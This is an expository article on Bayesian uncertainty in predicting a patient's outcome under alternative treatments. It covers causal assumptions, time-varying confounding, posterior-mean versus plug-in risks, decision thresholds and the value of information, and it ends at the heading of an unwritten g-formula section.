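# Bayesian Uncertainty in Predicting a Patient's Outcome under Different Treatments

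## What is being predicted, and what must be assumed?

Hospitals and clinics keep dated records of their patients' test results, diagnoses, drugs and doses. Researchers train statistical and machine-learning models on these records to predict how a patient would fare under each of several treatments. Most of these models give a single number, usually the average outcome. Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to whatever is unknown, instead give a distribution over the possible outcomes. Its width reflects both how much the training records leave unknown and how much outcomes vary among patients with similar records.

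The outcome being predicted may never happen. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) gives the example of a woman with a lung disease. Her clinic has measured her lung capacity several times, at irregular intervals, and has already given her doses of two drugs, coloured green and blue in the paper's diagram. Suppose the choice is now between one more dose of the green drug and two more doses of the blue one.

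Her *history*, $H$, consists of all her recorded measurements and treatments to date, with their times. A *treatment plan*, $a$, is a specified sequence of future treatments, such as the two blue doses with their dates. Her *potential outcome* $Y[a]$ is the lung capacity she would have at some later date under plan $a$, whether or not she follows it. So she has one potential outcome for green and another for blue, and her doctor will see at most one of them. The *expected outcome*, $E[Y[a]\mid H]$, is the average of $Y[a]$ over patients with her history. Giving no treatment is also a plan, and it is often the one that matters for judging how urgently a patient needs treatment.

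### Usual care and chosen plans

Most clinical risk scores instead predict $P(Y\mid H)$, what will happen to a patient with this history if doctors go on treating such patients as they treated those in the training records. This can differ greatly from the outcome under a chosen treatment plan. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) estimated both for 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis. Of 50-year-olds starting on haemodialysis, about 43% die within ten years if kidney transplants remain as available as they were. If nobody received a transplant, the figure would be 59–62%, depending on the method of estimation. The paper also discusses QRISK3, a score for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers began with people not taking statins and ignored any statins those people started later. Somebody who reads the score as the risk *without*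 statins will therefore underestimate that risk, and may decide against a drug that would have helped.

The standard warning about using predictions to choose treatment comes from a large mid-1990s project that set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its methods produced the rule that patients with asthma are at lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was correct as a prediction under usual care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The project's researchers rejected their most accurate models, neural networks, partly because they could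 not tell what other patterns of this kind the models might contain. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model to 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and found the asthma pattern again.

The explanation is a little less certain than it is in the usual retelling. According to the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought that hospitals had probably admitted most patients with asthma at once, possibly even to intensive care. They thought these patients had probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and come in earlier. If so, part of their low risk came from arriving early and not from anything the hospital did, which matters for predicting how they would do at home.

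Schulam and Saria see the asthma rule as one instance of a general fault, in which a model trained to predict outcomes under existing care learns the effects of the treatment policy along with the biology. They tested this on simulated patients by changing only the policy in the training data. A conventional model's risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.083 on average for the same patients, while the scores of a model built to predict the untreated potential outcome changed by 0.001. Under another policy that violated the second model's assumptions, its scores changed by 0.128, and it ranked patients less consistently than the conventional model did (a rank correlation of 0.562 against 0.640). Predicting the potential outcome therefore helps a great deal when the assumptions hold, but may not help at all when they fail.

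Acting on usual-care predictions creates a further problem because it changes usual care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant, whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. The hospital has a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, but reserves it for patients whose predicted chance is above 10%, so this patient does not receive it and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model predicts a zero chance of survival for similar patients.

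One way to try to predict a patient's risk under a different treatment is to change an input to an ordinary prediction model. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, did this with a heart-risk model for 453,451 people in New Zealand. The median five-year risk among smokers was 3.9%. Changing "current smoker" to "ex-smoker" lowered it to 2.5%, whereas methods designed to estimate the effect of quitting gave figures as high as 2.8%. For lowering blood pressure, these causal methods disagreed with each other by much more. One estimated that the median risk would fall from 4.9% to 3.2%, and another that it would fall only to 4.5%. Since causal methods can give such different answers, it helps to know what they all assume.

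### Three assumptions

$A$ is the treatment a patient in the records received, and $Y$ is the outcome that followed. The records can show $P(Y\mid A=a,H)$, how patients with history $H$ did when doctors gave them $a$. The woman with the lung disease needs $P(Y[a]\mid H)$. Getting from the first to the second requires three assumptions, which Hernán and Robins call "heroic" in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). They are easiest to state for a single treatment decision.

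*Consistency* means that the outcome on record is the potential outcome for the treatment on record:

$$Y=Y[a]\quad\text{whenever }A=a.$$

This assumption fails when one label covers several treatments, even though it looks like a tautology. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* states the requirement as the same dose and the same route of administration every time. If a hospital's records say only "dialysis", and its doctors use both short sessions and continuous filtering, there is no single outcome under dialysis to predict. Didelez (2025), in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, gives "former smoker" as an ill-defined treatment, because no trial could assign people to have smoked and quit in the past. The label covers people who quit after a few months of smoking and people who quit after decades. Lin and colleagues switched this same input, and its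 ambiguity may partly explain why the switch made quitting look so effective.

*Overlap*, which the textbook calls positivity, means that patients with a given history had some chance of receiving each treatment under comparison:

$$P(A=a\mid H=h)>0\quad\text{for every history }h\text{ that occurs.}$$

*From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a protocol under which a creatinine level above 3.0 always triggers dialysis. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.) The records then contain nobody above 3.0 who went without dialysis, so any prediction of how such patients would do without it is an extrapolation from healthier people. The pneumonia records partly had this problem too. If hospitals had sent *every* patient with asthma to intensive care, no method could have predicted from those records alone how such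 patients would do at home.

*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among patients with the same history, the treatment a patient received carries no further information about how that patient would do under $a$:

$$Y[a]\perp A\mid H.$$

*Causal Inference* uses the example of heart transplants. Suppose surgeons prefer to give hearts to non-smokers, and smoking is missing from the data. Among patients in equally critical condition, those who get a heart would then have lived longer even without it, so the transplant looks more effective than it is. Less clear-cut cases must be very common. Feng and colleagues list family preferences and informal judgements of frailty, which nobody enters in the chart.

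Put together, the assumptions give

$$P(Y[a]\mid H)=P(Y[a]\mid A=a,H)=P(Y\mid A=a,H).$$

The first equality follows from no unmeasured confounding and the second from consistency. Overlap guarantees that there are patients from whom to estimate the final term.

Researchers can partly check overlap by looking for histories in which everybody received the same treatment. They cannot check the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in the same way, because they would need to compare the outcomes of patients who received $a$ with the outcomes the other patients would have had under $a$, which nobody observed. Recording more of what doctors consider when choosing a treatment makes this assumption more believable, but it remains untestable. If the assumption is false, the prediction can be wrong without its interval being any wider.

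For irregular records, Schulam and Saria also assume that the timing of a measurement carries no information about its value beyond what the history already contains. This assumption would fail for the woman with the lung disease if she tended to book tests on days when her breathing was bad and nobody wrote that down. Her record would then make her look sicker than she usually is.

### When treatment changes the next measurement

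Most treatment plans involve several decisions, and the assumptions must hold at each one, given the patient's history up to that point. Overlap is the first assumption to weaken, because fewer patients remain on the plan after each decision. If half of those still on the plan follow it at each of ten steps, about one patient in a thousand follows it throughout.

Repeated treatment decisions also create a difficulty that a single decision does not. The scoping review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral therapy only once a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, had dropped below a threshold. The therapy then raised the count. The count and the treatment therefore influenced each other, and both influenced the patient's outcome. The bias that arises from such a loop is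 called *time-varying confounding*.

*An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) uses an invented study of a million people with two visits to show what the loop does to an ordinary regression. Half receive HIV treatment at the first visit. At the second visit the clinic measures viral load, and patients with a high load are more likely to receive treatment from then on (69%, compared with 31% of the rest). The outcome is the CD4 count at the end. By construction, treatment at both visits raises the average count by 50.0 compared with treatment at neither.

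A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients gives 60.9, which is too high because viral load affects who gets the second treatment and is also related to the outcome. The obvious remedy is to include viral load in the regression. That gives 42.6, which is too low. The counts behind it show where the rest has gone:

| Viral load at second visit | Mean CD4, never treated | Mean CD4, always treated | Difference | Share of patients without early treatment | Share of patients with early treatment |
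|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87.3 | 130.2 | 42.9 | 61% | 39% |
| High | 119.7 | 162.8 | 43.2 | 39% | 61% |

Within each row the difference is about 43. But early treatment also moves people from one row to the other, and the rows differ by about 32 in CD4 count. Shifting some 21% of patients across that gap is worth roughly 7, which makes up the missing amount. A regression that holds viral load fixed leaves this out. (In the invented data a high viral load goes with a *higher* CD4 count, the reverse of what doctors see in HIV. The arithmetic does not depend on it.)

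Holding the later measurement fixed can also bias the comparison if something unrecorded, such as a resistant strain of the virus, affects both viral load and the final outcome. A patient whose viral load is high despite early treatment probably has such a strain, while an untreated patient with the same load may well not. Comparing the two therefore makes early treatment look worse than it is, even though nothing unrecorded influenced who received it.

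In the example, the g-formula gives the correct answer, 50.0, by averaging over the viral loads that each plan would produce. Leaving the measurement out is wrong, and so is adjusting for it in the usual way.

The error can be large in real data. *Handling time varying confounding in observational research* (Mansournia, Etminan and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of the early HIV drug zidovudine. A conventional survival model, adjusted for CD4 count over time, estimated that the death rate of men always on the drug was 0.4 times that of men never on it. A method suited to the feedback gave an estimate of 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0. The usual adjustment made the treatment look better than it was in this study but worse than it was in the invented one, so no rule of thumb can correct the answer afterwards. As Mansournia and colleagues say, even the 0.7 estimate assumes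 no uncontrolled confounding.

### The Bayesian vocabulary

A prediction model has parameters, written $\omega$: the numbers that determine how its predictions depend on history and plan. The *prior* $p(\omega)$ is a probability distribution over the parameters before the training records $\mathcal D$ come in. The *likelihood* $p(\mathcal D\mid\omega)$ is the probability of the recorded outcomes for given parameter values. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the *posterior*:

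$$p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega).$$

*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about $\omega$, measured by the spread of the posterior. *Outcome uncertainty* is the variation in outcome among patients with the same history and the same plan. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Hess, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) calls parameter uncertainty "model uncertainty" and notes that it falls as the number of patients grows, while outcome uncertainty does not.

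A *credible interval* contains a parameter, or an average such as a risk, with a stated posterior probability. A *prediction interval* is meant to contain the patient's own outcome with a stated probability, so it has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty. In a made-up example, the average lung capacity under the blue plan for patients with the woman's history might have a 95% credible interval of 60 to 64% of normal, while the 95% prediction interval for her own lung capacity is 48 to 76%. With four times as many training patients, the credible interval would shrink to about 61 to 63%, but the prediction interval would stay the same to the nearest whole number. These names are not used consistently in the literature. For example, Hess and colleagues use "credible interval" when the question is whether a tumour will shrink by a given amount, which is a question about the outcome itself.

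*Coverage* is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a model gives 95% intervals for a thousand patients, about 950 of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only 800 do, the intervals are too narrow.

A prediction for the woman with the lung disease is a prediction about people who share her *recorded* history, so the common term "individual prediction" is a little misleading. The dialysis model of van Geloven and colleagues used only age and type of dialysis, so its 43% applies to 50-year-olds starting on haemodialysis, including some with failing hearts and some who are otherwise well. Recording more about each patient makes the group more alike and may make part of the outcome uncertainty predictable, but it also leaves fewer past patients who match.

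## When does a single expected outcome mislead?

A correct expected outcome can still leave out information the treatment decision depends on, such as the chance of a very bad result. The expected outcome can also be wrong because the method used to calculate it treated uncertain parameters as known.

### A better average with a worse tail

Chemotherapy lowers the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacterial infection. In an invented example, an oncologist is choosing between two doses. A model predicts that the patient's count will fall to 1.2 billion cells per litre on average under dose A and to 1.0 under dose B, and a count below 0.5 means a danger of serious infection. Going by the averages, A is better. But the standard deviation is 0.6 under A and only 0.2 under B. If both distributions are normal, the risks of falling below 0.5 are

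$$P(Y[A]<0.5)=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.5-1.2}{0.6}\right)\approx 12\%,\qquad P(Y[B]<0.5)=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{0.5-1.0}{0.2}\right)\approx 0.6\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The dose with the better average is about twenty times as likely to put the patient in danger.

The normal distribution is a crude choice because it gives about a 2% chance of a negative count under A. Log-normal distributions, which allow only positive values, give risks of about 5% under A and 0.03% under B with the same means and standard deviations. B is still much safer, but the estimated risk under A has more than halved. A mean and standard deviation may therefore not be enough to estimate the risk, and the shape of the lower tail is hard to learn because few patients have counts that low.

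Both kinds of uncertainty add to the probability in the tail. Suppose that counts under A vary between similar patients with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the model's uncertainty about their average has a standard deviation of 0.33. Because variances add, the total standard deviation is 0.6. Including only the variation between patients would give a risk of 8% instead of 12%.

### Averaging over the parameters

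When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as death within 30 days, the expected outcome is a risk. Call it $\pi(\omega)$ for given parameters $\omega$. A *plug-in prediction* is $\pi(\hat\omega)$, the risk under the single best-fitting set of parameters $\hat\omega$. But nobody knows the parameters, so the probability of the outcome given the training records is an average over the posterior:

$$P(Y[a]=1\mid H,\mathcal D)=\int \pi(\omega)\,p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)\,d\omega=E[\pi(\omega)\mid\mathcal D].$$

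This *posterior mean* risk differs from the plug-in prediction because risk is usually a curved function of the parameters. Logistic regression, for instance, weights a patient's characteristics by the parameters, adds them up into a score $\eta$ (the log-odds), and converts the score to a risk with $g(\eta)=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Suppose the score is equally likely to be $-2$ or $-4$. The corresponding risks are 11.9% and 1.8%, which average to 6.9%. Plugging in the average score, $-3$, gives 4.7%.

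If the posterior for the score has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a second-order expansion around $\mu$ gives

$$E[g(\eta)]\approx p+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,p(1-p)(1-2p),\qquad p=g(\mu).$$

The first-order term drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero. The correction is positive for risks below one half and negative above it, so averaging moves predictions towards 50%, and moves them further when the prediction is more uncertain. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) uses the example of Sam, a 61-year-old who has had a heart attack. A model fitted to 500 patients, 27 of whom died, gives Sam a plug-in risk of 0.032 with a 95% credible interval from 0.011 to 0.085. That interval implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.54, for which the formula gives 0.036, the same as the exact calculation.

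Even a small difference between risk estimates can reverse a decision. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation estimates his risk at 0.051, so he would have the biopsy. Bootstrapping, which refits the model to many resampled copies of the data, gives a distribution of risks with a mean of 0.047. Based on that mean, he would not have the biopsy.

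The direction of this shift is odd, because at such a low risk the curvature should push the mean above the plug-in value. It does push the mean above the median of 0.043, but the distribution as a whole is lower than the original prediction. This may be because models refitted to resampled data overfit more and so give more extreme risks. If so, the usual bootstrap correction for bias would raise the original estimate to about 0.055, and the man would have the biopsy after all. The example is good evidence that small changes can flip a decision near the threshold, but weaker evidence that no biopsy was the right answer.

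Sadatsafavi and Riley tested whether averaging helps more generally. They used GUSTO-I, a trial of emergency treatments for heart attack with 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. They drew 500 samples at each of three sizes (250, 500 and 1,000 patients). They fitted a logistic regression with seven predictors to each sample and tested it on the patients left out. They did this with a flat prior, which treats all parameter values as equally plausible, and with three other priors that pull the predictors' effects towards zero in different ways.

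Their main measure was *net benefit*, the proportion of patients whom a model rightly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for those it selects needlessly. They subtracted the net benefit of the better default, treating everybody or nobody, and divided by the death rate. Zero on this scale means that the model is no more useful than the default. These are the results for models trained on 250 patients, when doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 2%:

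| Prior | Plug-in | Posterior mean | Patients the plug-in would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.0186 | 0.0217 | 520 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0137 | 0.0212 | 327 |
| Log-F | 0.0071 | 0.0236 | 401 |
| Bayesian ridge | 0.0087 | 0.0139 | 295 |

The posterior mean did better than the plug-in in all 36 combinations of prior, sample size and threshold, although one difference was within the simulation's noise. The advantage shrank as the samples grew. With a flat prior and a 2% threshold, the plug-in needed 1,392 patients to match the posterior mean with 1,000.

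These gains are small in absolute terms. With 500 patients and the same threshold, averaging raised the score by about a fifth, from 0.0253 to 0.0303 across the four priors. This is like rightly treating three or four more patients in every 10,000, with no additional needless treatments. Much of the improvement came from a better prior alone. In the table, replacing the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior raises the *plug-in* score from −0.0186 to 0.0137, which is most of the way to the posterior mean's score. The choice of prior also affects Sam's predictions more than averaging does. Averaging adds 0.004 to the risk under most of the priors, while changing the prior moves the plug-in prediction from 0.032 to as much as 0.044.

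Averaging did not always perform better on synthetic data. Sadatsafavi and Riley ran 4,500 simulations over 81 designs, with 5, 10 or 30 predictors, outcome rates of 5%, 15% or 30%, and between 2.5 and 10 outcome events per predictor. With the fewest events and the Jeffreys prior, averaging helped as much as increasing the events per predictor from 2.5 to 3.9 when the treatment threshold was low. When the threshold was high, averaging lowered the score from 0.0900 to 0.0810, and it also lowered the score under the other three priors.

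That result is consistent with theory, which guarantees that the posterior mean is the best number for such decisions only on average over the prior. The guarantee is of little use if the prior describes the world badly. The highest score at that threshold, 0.1046, came from another posterior mean, computed without the normal approximation and with a prior that resembled the way the simulation generated the predictors' effects.

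### How much evidence is behind the number?

A doctor who sees only a predicted risk cannot tell how much evidence supports it, even if it was computed correctly. Riley and colleagues fitted the same kind of model twice to the GUSTO-I data, once to all 40,830 patients and once to a random 500, of whom 35 had died. They refitted each model 10,000 times to resampled data and compared the results for the same five people. The small model gave one of them a 24% risk of dying within 30 days, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

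A single expected outcome may also hide more uncertainty for some groups of patients than for others. Riley and colleagues cite a Bayesian model by Fanconi and colleagues that predicts cancer patients' risk of needing acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for the other ethnic groups. Point estimates alone would not have shown this difference.

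How much a wide interval matters depends on whether it includes the risk threshold for treatment. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) uses the example of statins, which doctors typically consider once the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke reaches 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% is very wide, but every value in it leads to the same prescription. A narrower interval from 5% to 30% may be much more of a problem because it includes the 10% threshold. By this standard, the heart-attack patient's interval of 8% to 58% would matter for a treatment with a threshold of 20%, but hardly at all for one with a threshold of 5%.

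### Picking the winner

Comparing treatments adds an error that a single prediction does not have. Suppose three treatments are equally good, and a model estimates the benefit of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard error of 1. Every estimate is right on average. But the doctor picks the highest, and the expected value of the highest of three is

$$E[\max(Z_1,Z_2,Z_3)]=\frac{3}{2\sqrt\pi}\approx 0.85,$$

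where the $Z_i$ are the three errors and $\pi$ is, for once, the mathematical constant. So the chosen treatment looks better than it is by 0.85 standard errors on average. With ten equally good treatments the figure is 1.5, and with a hundred it is 2.5.

The highest estimate is more likely to belong to the treatment with the least evidence. If three treatments are equally effective, but one estimate has a standard error of 2 and the other two have standard errors of 0.2, the poorly studied treatment will have the highest estimate about 48% of the time. With equal standard errors, it would have the highest estimate a third of the time.

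A suitable prior reduces the problem. Suppose the prior for the treatments' true benefits has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard error of 1, the posterior mean is one fifth of the raw estimate, and the winner's expected advantage falls from 0.85 to 0.17. If the prior correctly describes how treatments differ, the winner's posterior mean is right on average even after the selection. A flat prior leaves the raw estimates unchanged, so a Bayesian analysis that uses one does not reduce the problem.

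The problem gets worse when a computer searches through treatment plans, because it can try far more of them than a doctor would and will choose one whose benefits the model greatly overestimates. Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus (2026) studied this in *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization*, using simulators of lung cancer and Covid-19 that can compute the true result of any plan. They trained a neural network on simulated patients and searched for the plan with the lowest predicted penalty for bad outcomes and intense treatment. In one Covid-19 example, the chosen plan was far from the true optimum, and the simulated patient did not respond as the network had predicted.

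Their remedy adds a penalty $R(a)$ for plans under which the predicted and true courses of the disease probably differ, which they estimate from patients held out of training. Under their assumptions, and with a large enough weight $\lambda$,

$$\text{true cost}(a)\;\le\;\text{predicted cost}(a)+\lambda R(a),$$

so a plan that makes the right-hand side small cannot turn out much worse than promised. On two lung-cancer tasks, the true cost of the resulting plans was on average 0.07 and 0.19 times that of the plans from the unpenalised search.

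Schneider and colleagues also tried penalising plans by the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of networks, which gave 0.39 and 0.66 on the same tasks. With a heavier penalty on the Covid-19 task, this method's plans had on average 11.9 times the cost of the unpenalised ones, though a standard deviation of 33 suggests that a few very bad runs account for most of that average. This is some evidence against using a model's own uncertainty to constrain a search. But the penalty was the largest random variation that any network in the ensemble predicted, which is closer to outcome uncertainty than to parameter uncertainty. A posterior over the parameters might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

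The successful penalty could still make plans worse when the model did not observe the patient's full state, or when strong confounding affected who received which treatment. On the real records of 10,826 patients with septic shock, the penalty had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the mismatch between predicted and observed trajectories. Nobody can know how the newly proposed plans would have turned out for these patients.

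Errors in a patient's measurements can do similar damage. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tested a learned policy that sets cancer drug doses and treats readings of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, as exact. Realistic errors in the readings removed much of that policy's benefit, but a policy trained with random errors kept the benefit of adapting the dose.

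### The case for a single number

Many statisticians think that a doctor choosing a treatment needs only one number per option, and for yes-or-no outcomes they have a proof. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the bad outcome, and $C$ the harm of treating one who would not. If the risk without treatment is $\pi$, the expected gain from treating is

$$B\pi-C(1-\pi).$$

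When $\pi$ is itself uncertain, the gain has to be averaged over the posterior. Because the expression is linear in $\pi$, the average depends only on $E[\pi]$, and treatment is worthwhile when

$$E[\pi]\;\ge\; z=\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

A man who would have a biopsy at a 5% risk is therefore acting as if finding a cancer were worth 19 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. The variance of $\pi$ doesn't affect the choice, so a patient whose risk is known to be 24% and one whose risk could be anywhere from 8% to 58%, with a mean of 24%, should choose the same way if they have the same $B$ and $C$.

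The argument also works when the model predicts a separate risk for each plan. Suppose the risk of the bad outcome is $\pi_0$ without treatment and $\pi_1$ with it, the bad outcome carries a loss $L$, and treatment itself carries a loss $c$. Treatment is then at least as good as no treatment when $E[\pi_0]-E[\pi_1]\ge c/L$, so the choice again depends only on the posterior means.

A patient either dies within 30 days or does not, so a single probability describes the entire distribution of the outcome. That probability already accounts for uncertainty about the risk.

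By the same formula, small errors do little harm. Dividing the expected gain by $B$ gives $(E[\pi]-z)/(1-z)$. Plug-in error changes a decision most easily when $E[\pi]$ is near $z$, where a wrong decision does the least harm. If the man's risk really is 0.047 and he has the biopsy anyway, he loses about 0.003 of the benefit of finding a cancer.

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, applied this reasoning to health systems deciding which treatments to provide. A health system cannot put off the choice until the evidence is conclusive, because continuing the present treatment is also a choice. It should therefore pick the option with the highest mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Insisting on significance means giving patients the treatment that is probably worse, and they lose health as a result. For Claxton, the distribution around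 the mean matters only for deciding whether to gather more evidence.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. The downtown bus gets there in time on 70% of days and the crosstown bus on 67%. Although the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points in favour of the downtown bus to 7 against it, the statistician should still take the downtown bus.

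They also show that a useful model may need a much larger study to reach statistical significance. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, using the model at a threshold of 10% would spare 9 in every 100 men an unnecessary biopsy. Showing that this benefit was statistically significant would take a study four or five times as large. At a threshold of 7.5%, showing a significant benefit would take about 12,000 men.

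Gerds and Kattan raise a separate objection in their book *Medical Risk Prediction Models* (2021). They say that intervals around a predicted risk are of limited use, mainly because they are hard to interpret. A doctor who tells a patient that 30 of 100 people like her will die within five years has already told her that nobody knows whether she will be one of them. Adding that the 30 might be 20 or 45 gives her a second kind of uncertainty to make sense of. Riley and colleagues, who want models to quantify uncertainty, agree that doctors should not always tell patients about it.

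The threshold argument seems correct for a single yes-or-no decision with fixed utilities. But it does not support current practice, because it requires the posterior mean and most models in use report a plug-in prediction. Computing the posterior mean requires the posterior, or a good approximation to it, even if the patient will never be shown an interval.

### Outcomes that are not yes or no

With a continuous outcome, expected utility $E[u(Y[a])]$ depends only on the expected outcome $E[Y[a]]$ if utility is linear, meaning that each additional unit is worth the same. If utility is nonlinear, expected utility usually also depends on other features of the distribution of $Y[a]$.

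The two chemotherapy doses show how much this can matter. Suppose each 0.1 on the neutrophil count is worth one point, and falling below 0.5 costs an additional $K$ points. With the normal distributions, the expected utilities are

$$12-0.122K\ \text{ for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10-0.006K\ \text{ for B}.$$

A is better if $K$ is below about 17, and B is better above that. A serious infection could easily count for more than 17 points to one patient and less to another, for instance if the first lives alone and far from a hospital. Their doctor can work out the better dose for each patient from the two distributions, but not from the averages of 1.2 and 1.0.

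The decision still comes down to one number per plan, the expected utility, but the developers of a model do not know the utilities of everyone who will use it. If they fix one threshold in advance, such as 0.5, they can report the risk of crossing it, and the yes-or-no argument applies again. If patients and doctors are to use their own thresholds and trade-offs, the model has to supply the distribution.

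For this purpose, the split between parameter and outcome uncertainty does not matter, because uncertainty affects the expected utility only through the total spread of $Y[a]$.

Separating uncertainty about a risk from chance variation matters when one model serves many patients, even if the outcome is a yes or a no. Suppose a hospital expects 1,000 patients who each have a 24% risk of needing intensive care. If the 24% is exact and the patients are independent, the hospital should plan for between about 214 and 266 to need it. If the risk could be anywhere from 8% to 58%, the number could be 80 or 580, because an error in the model's parameters affects all the patients together. The harm from running out of beds does not rise linearly with the number of patients, so the hospital needs the distribution of that number, even though decisions about individual patients do not require it.

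### When more information is an option

The proof assumes that the doctor must choose now, with the information at hand. Often it is possible to find out more first. If $U(a,\omega)$ is the expected utility of plan $a$ when the parameters are $\omega$, the most that anyone should pay to learn the parameters is

$$E_\omega\big[\max_a U(a,\omega)\big]-\max_a E_\omega\big[U(a,\omega)\big].$$

The first term is the expected result of choosing after learning $\omega$, and the second is the expected result of choosing now. The difference is the *expected value of perfect information* about the parameters. It is zero if the same plan is best for every plausible $\omega$.

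Suppose two patients each have a treatment threshold of 5% and a posterior mean risk of 6%. The first patient's risk is certainly 6%. The second has an unusual combination of illnesses, and their risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Both should accept treatment if they have to decide today. More research cannot change the first patient's decision, but it has an even chance of showing that the second patient's risk is 2%, which would spare them a treatment that does more harm than good. In units of $B$, the chance of avoiding that treatment is worth about 0.016, more than the 0.011 that either patient can expect to gain from being treated today.

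In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decline a biopsy even at 10%, so a more precise estimate would not help him. A healthy 40-year-old might want a biopsy at 10%, so he has a reason to ask for more information.

Sadatsafavi and Riley suggest using this sort of analysis at the bedside to find patients whose predictions are uncertain enough to call for a more definitive test. But if the test settles whether the patient has the disease, its value depends only on the posterior mean. In the example above, a perfect and harmless test would be worth about 0.05 to each patient, since it would tell them whether they were among the 6%. A wide credible interval is a reason to collect more training data, consult a larger registry or look for a better model.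 Whether to test the patient depends instead on how much the test would reveal about that patient, which can be a lot even when the parameters are known exactly.

Vickers and colleagues also separate the decision to use a model from the decision to collect more data. If a biopsy model has the highest estimated net benefit but the lower end of its interval suggests it could do real harm, they would have doctors use it immediately while researchers collect more data.

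That advice is easiest to accept when the first choice can be undone. Suppose a drug and an operation both have an expected benefit of 5 points. The drug's benefit is equally likely to be 15 or −5, and the doctor can tell which after a few days and stop the drug before it does lasting harm. The option to stop raises the drug's expected benefit to half of 15, or 7.5, while the irreversible operation stays at 5. Comparing only the original expected benefits would miss this reason to start with the drug, because it depends on the distribution of possible outcomes.

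## How do past records become a distribution over future outcomes?

For a yes-or-no outcome, averaging over the posterior gives a single risk. For other outcomes, the same averaging gives a whole distribution, the *posterior predictive distribution*, which reflects both parameter and outcome uncertainty:

$$p(Y[a]\mid H,\mathcal D)=\int p(Y[a]\mid H,\omega)\;p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)\,d\omega.$$

The factor $p(Y[a]\mid H,\omega)$ is the distribution of this patient's potential outcome if the parameters are $\omega$, and the posterior $p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)$ weights each set of parameters. The records $\mathcal D$ appear only in the posterior because, once the parameters are known, other patients' records provide no further information about this patient. Hess and colleagues use this integral to define what their model should predict for a new patient under any future sequence of treatments.

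The integral can be solved exactly for only a few models, so a computer usually approximates it by sampling. It draws parameters from the posterior, draws an outcome using those parameters, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the outcomes form a 95% prediction interval, and the share beyond a dangerous threshold estimates the risk of crossing it.

### Splitting the variance

The variance of the posterior predictive distribution is the sum of two parts:

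$$\operatorname{Var}(Y[a]\mid H,\mathcal D)=\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y[a]\mid H,\omega)\mid\mathcal D\big]}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y[a]\mid H,\omega]\mid\mathcal D\big)}_{\text{parameter uncertainty}}.$$

Suppose a model predicts that a patient's systolic blood pressure will be 135 mmHg after three months on a drug. The expected pressure has a standard deviation of 6 mmHg across the plausible parameter values, and similar patients vary around their expected pressure with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$ mmHg. If both distributions are normal, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 115 to 155 mmHg.

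Four times as many training patients would reduce the 6 to about 3 and leave the 8 unchanged. The total would then fall from 10 to $\sqrt{3^2+8^2}\approx 8.5$, and the interval would be 118 to 152. No amount of data could bring the total below 8, so quadrupling the records achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction. This assumes that the additional patients resemble this one. If she is 90 and the new records come from 50-year-olds, the 6 may hardly change.

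### The g-formula by hand

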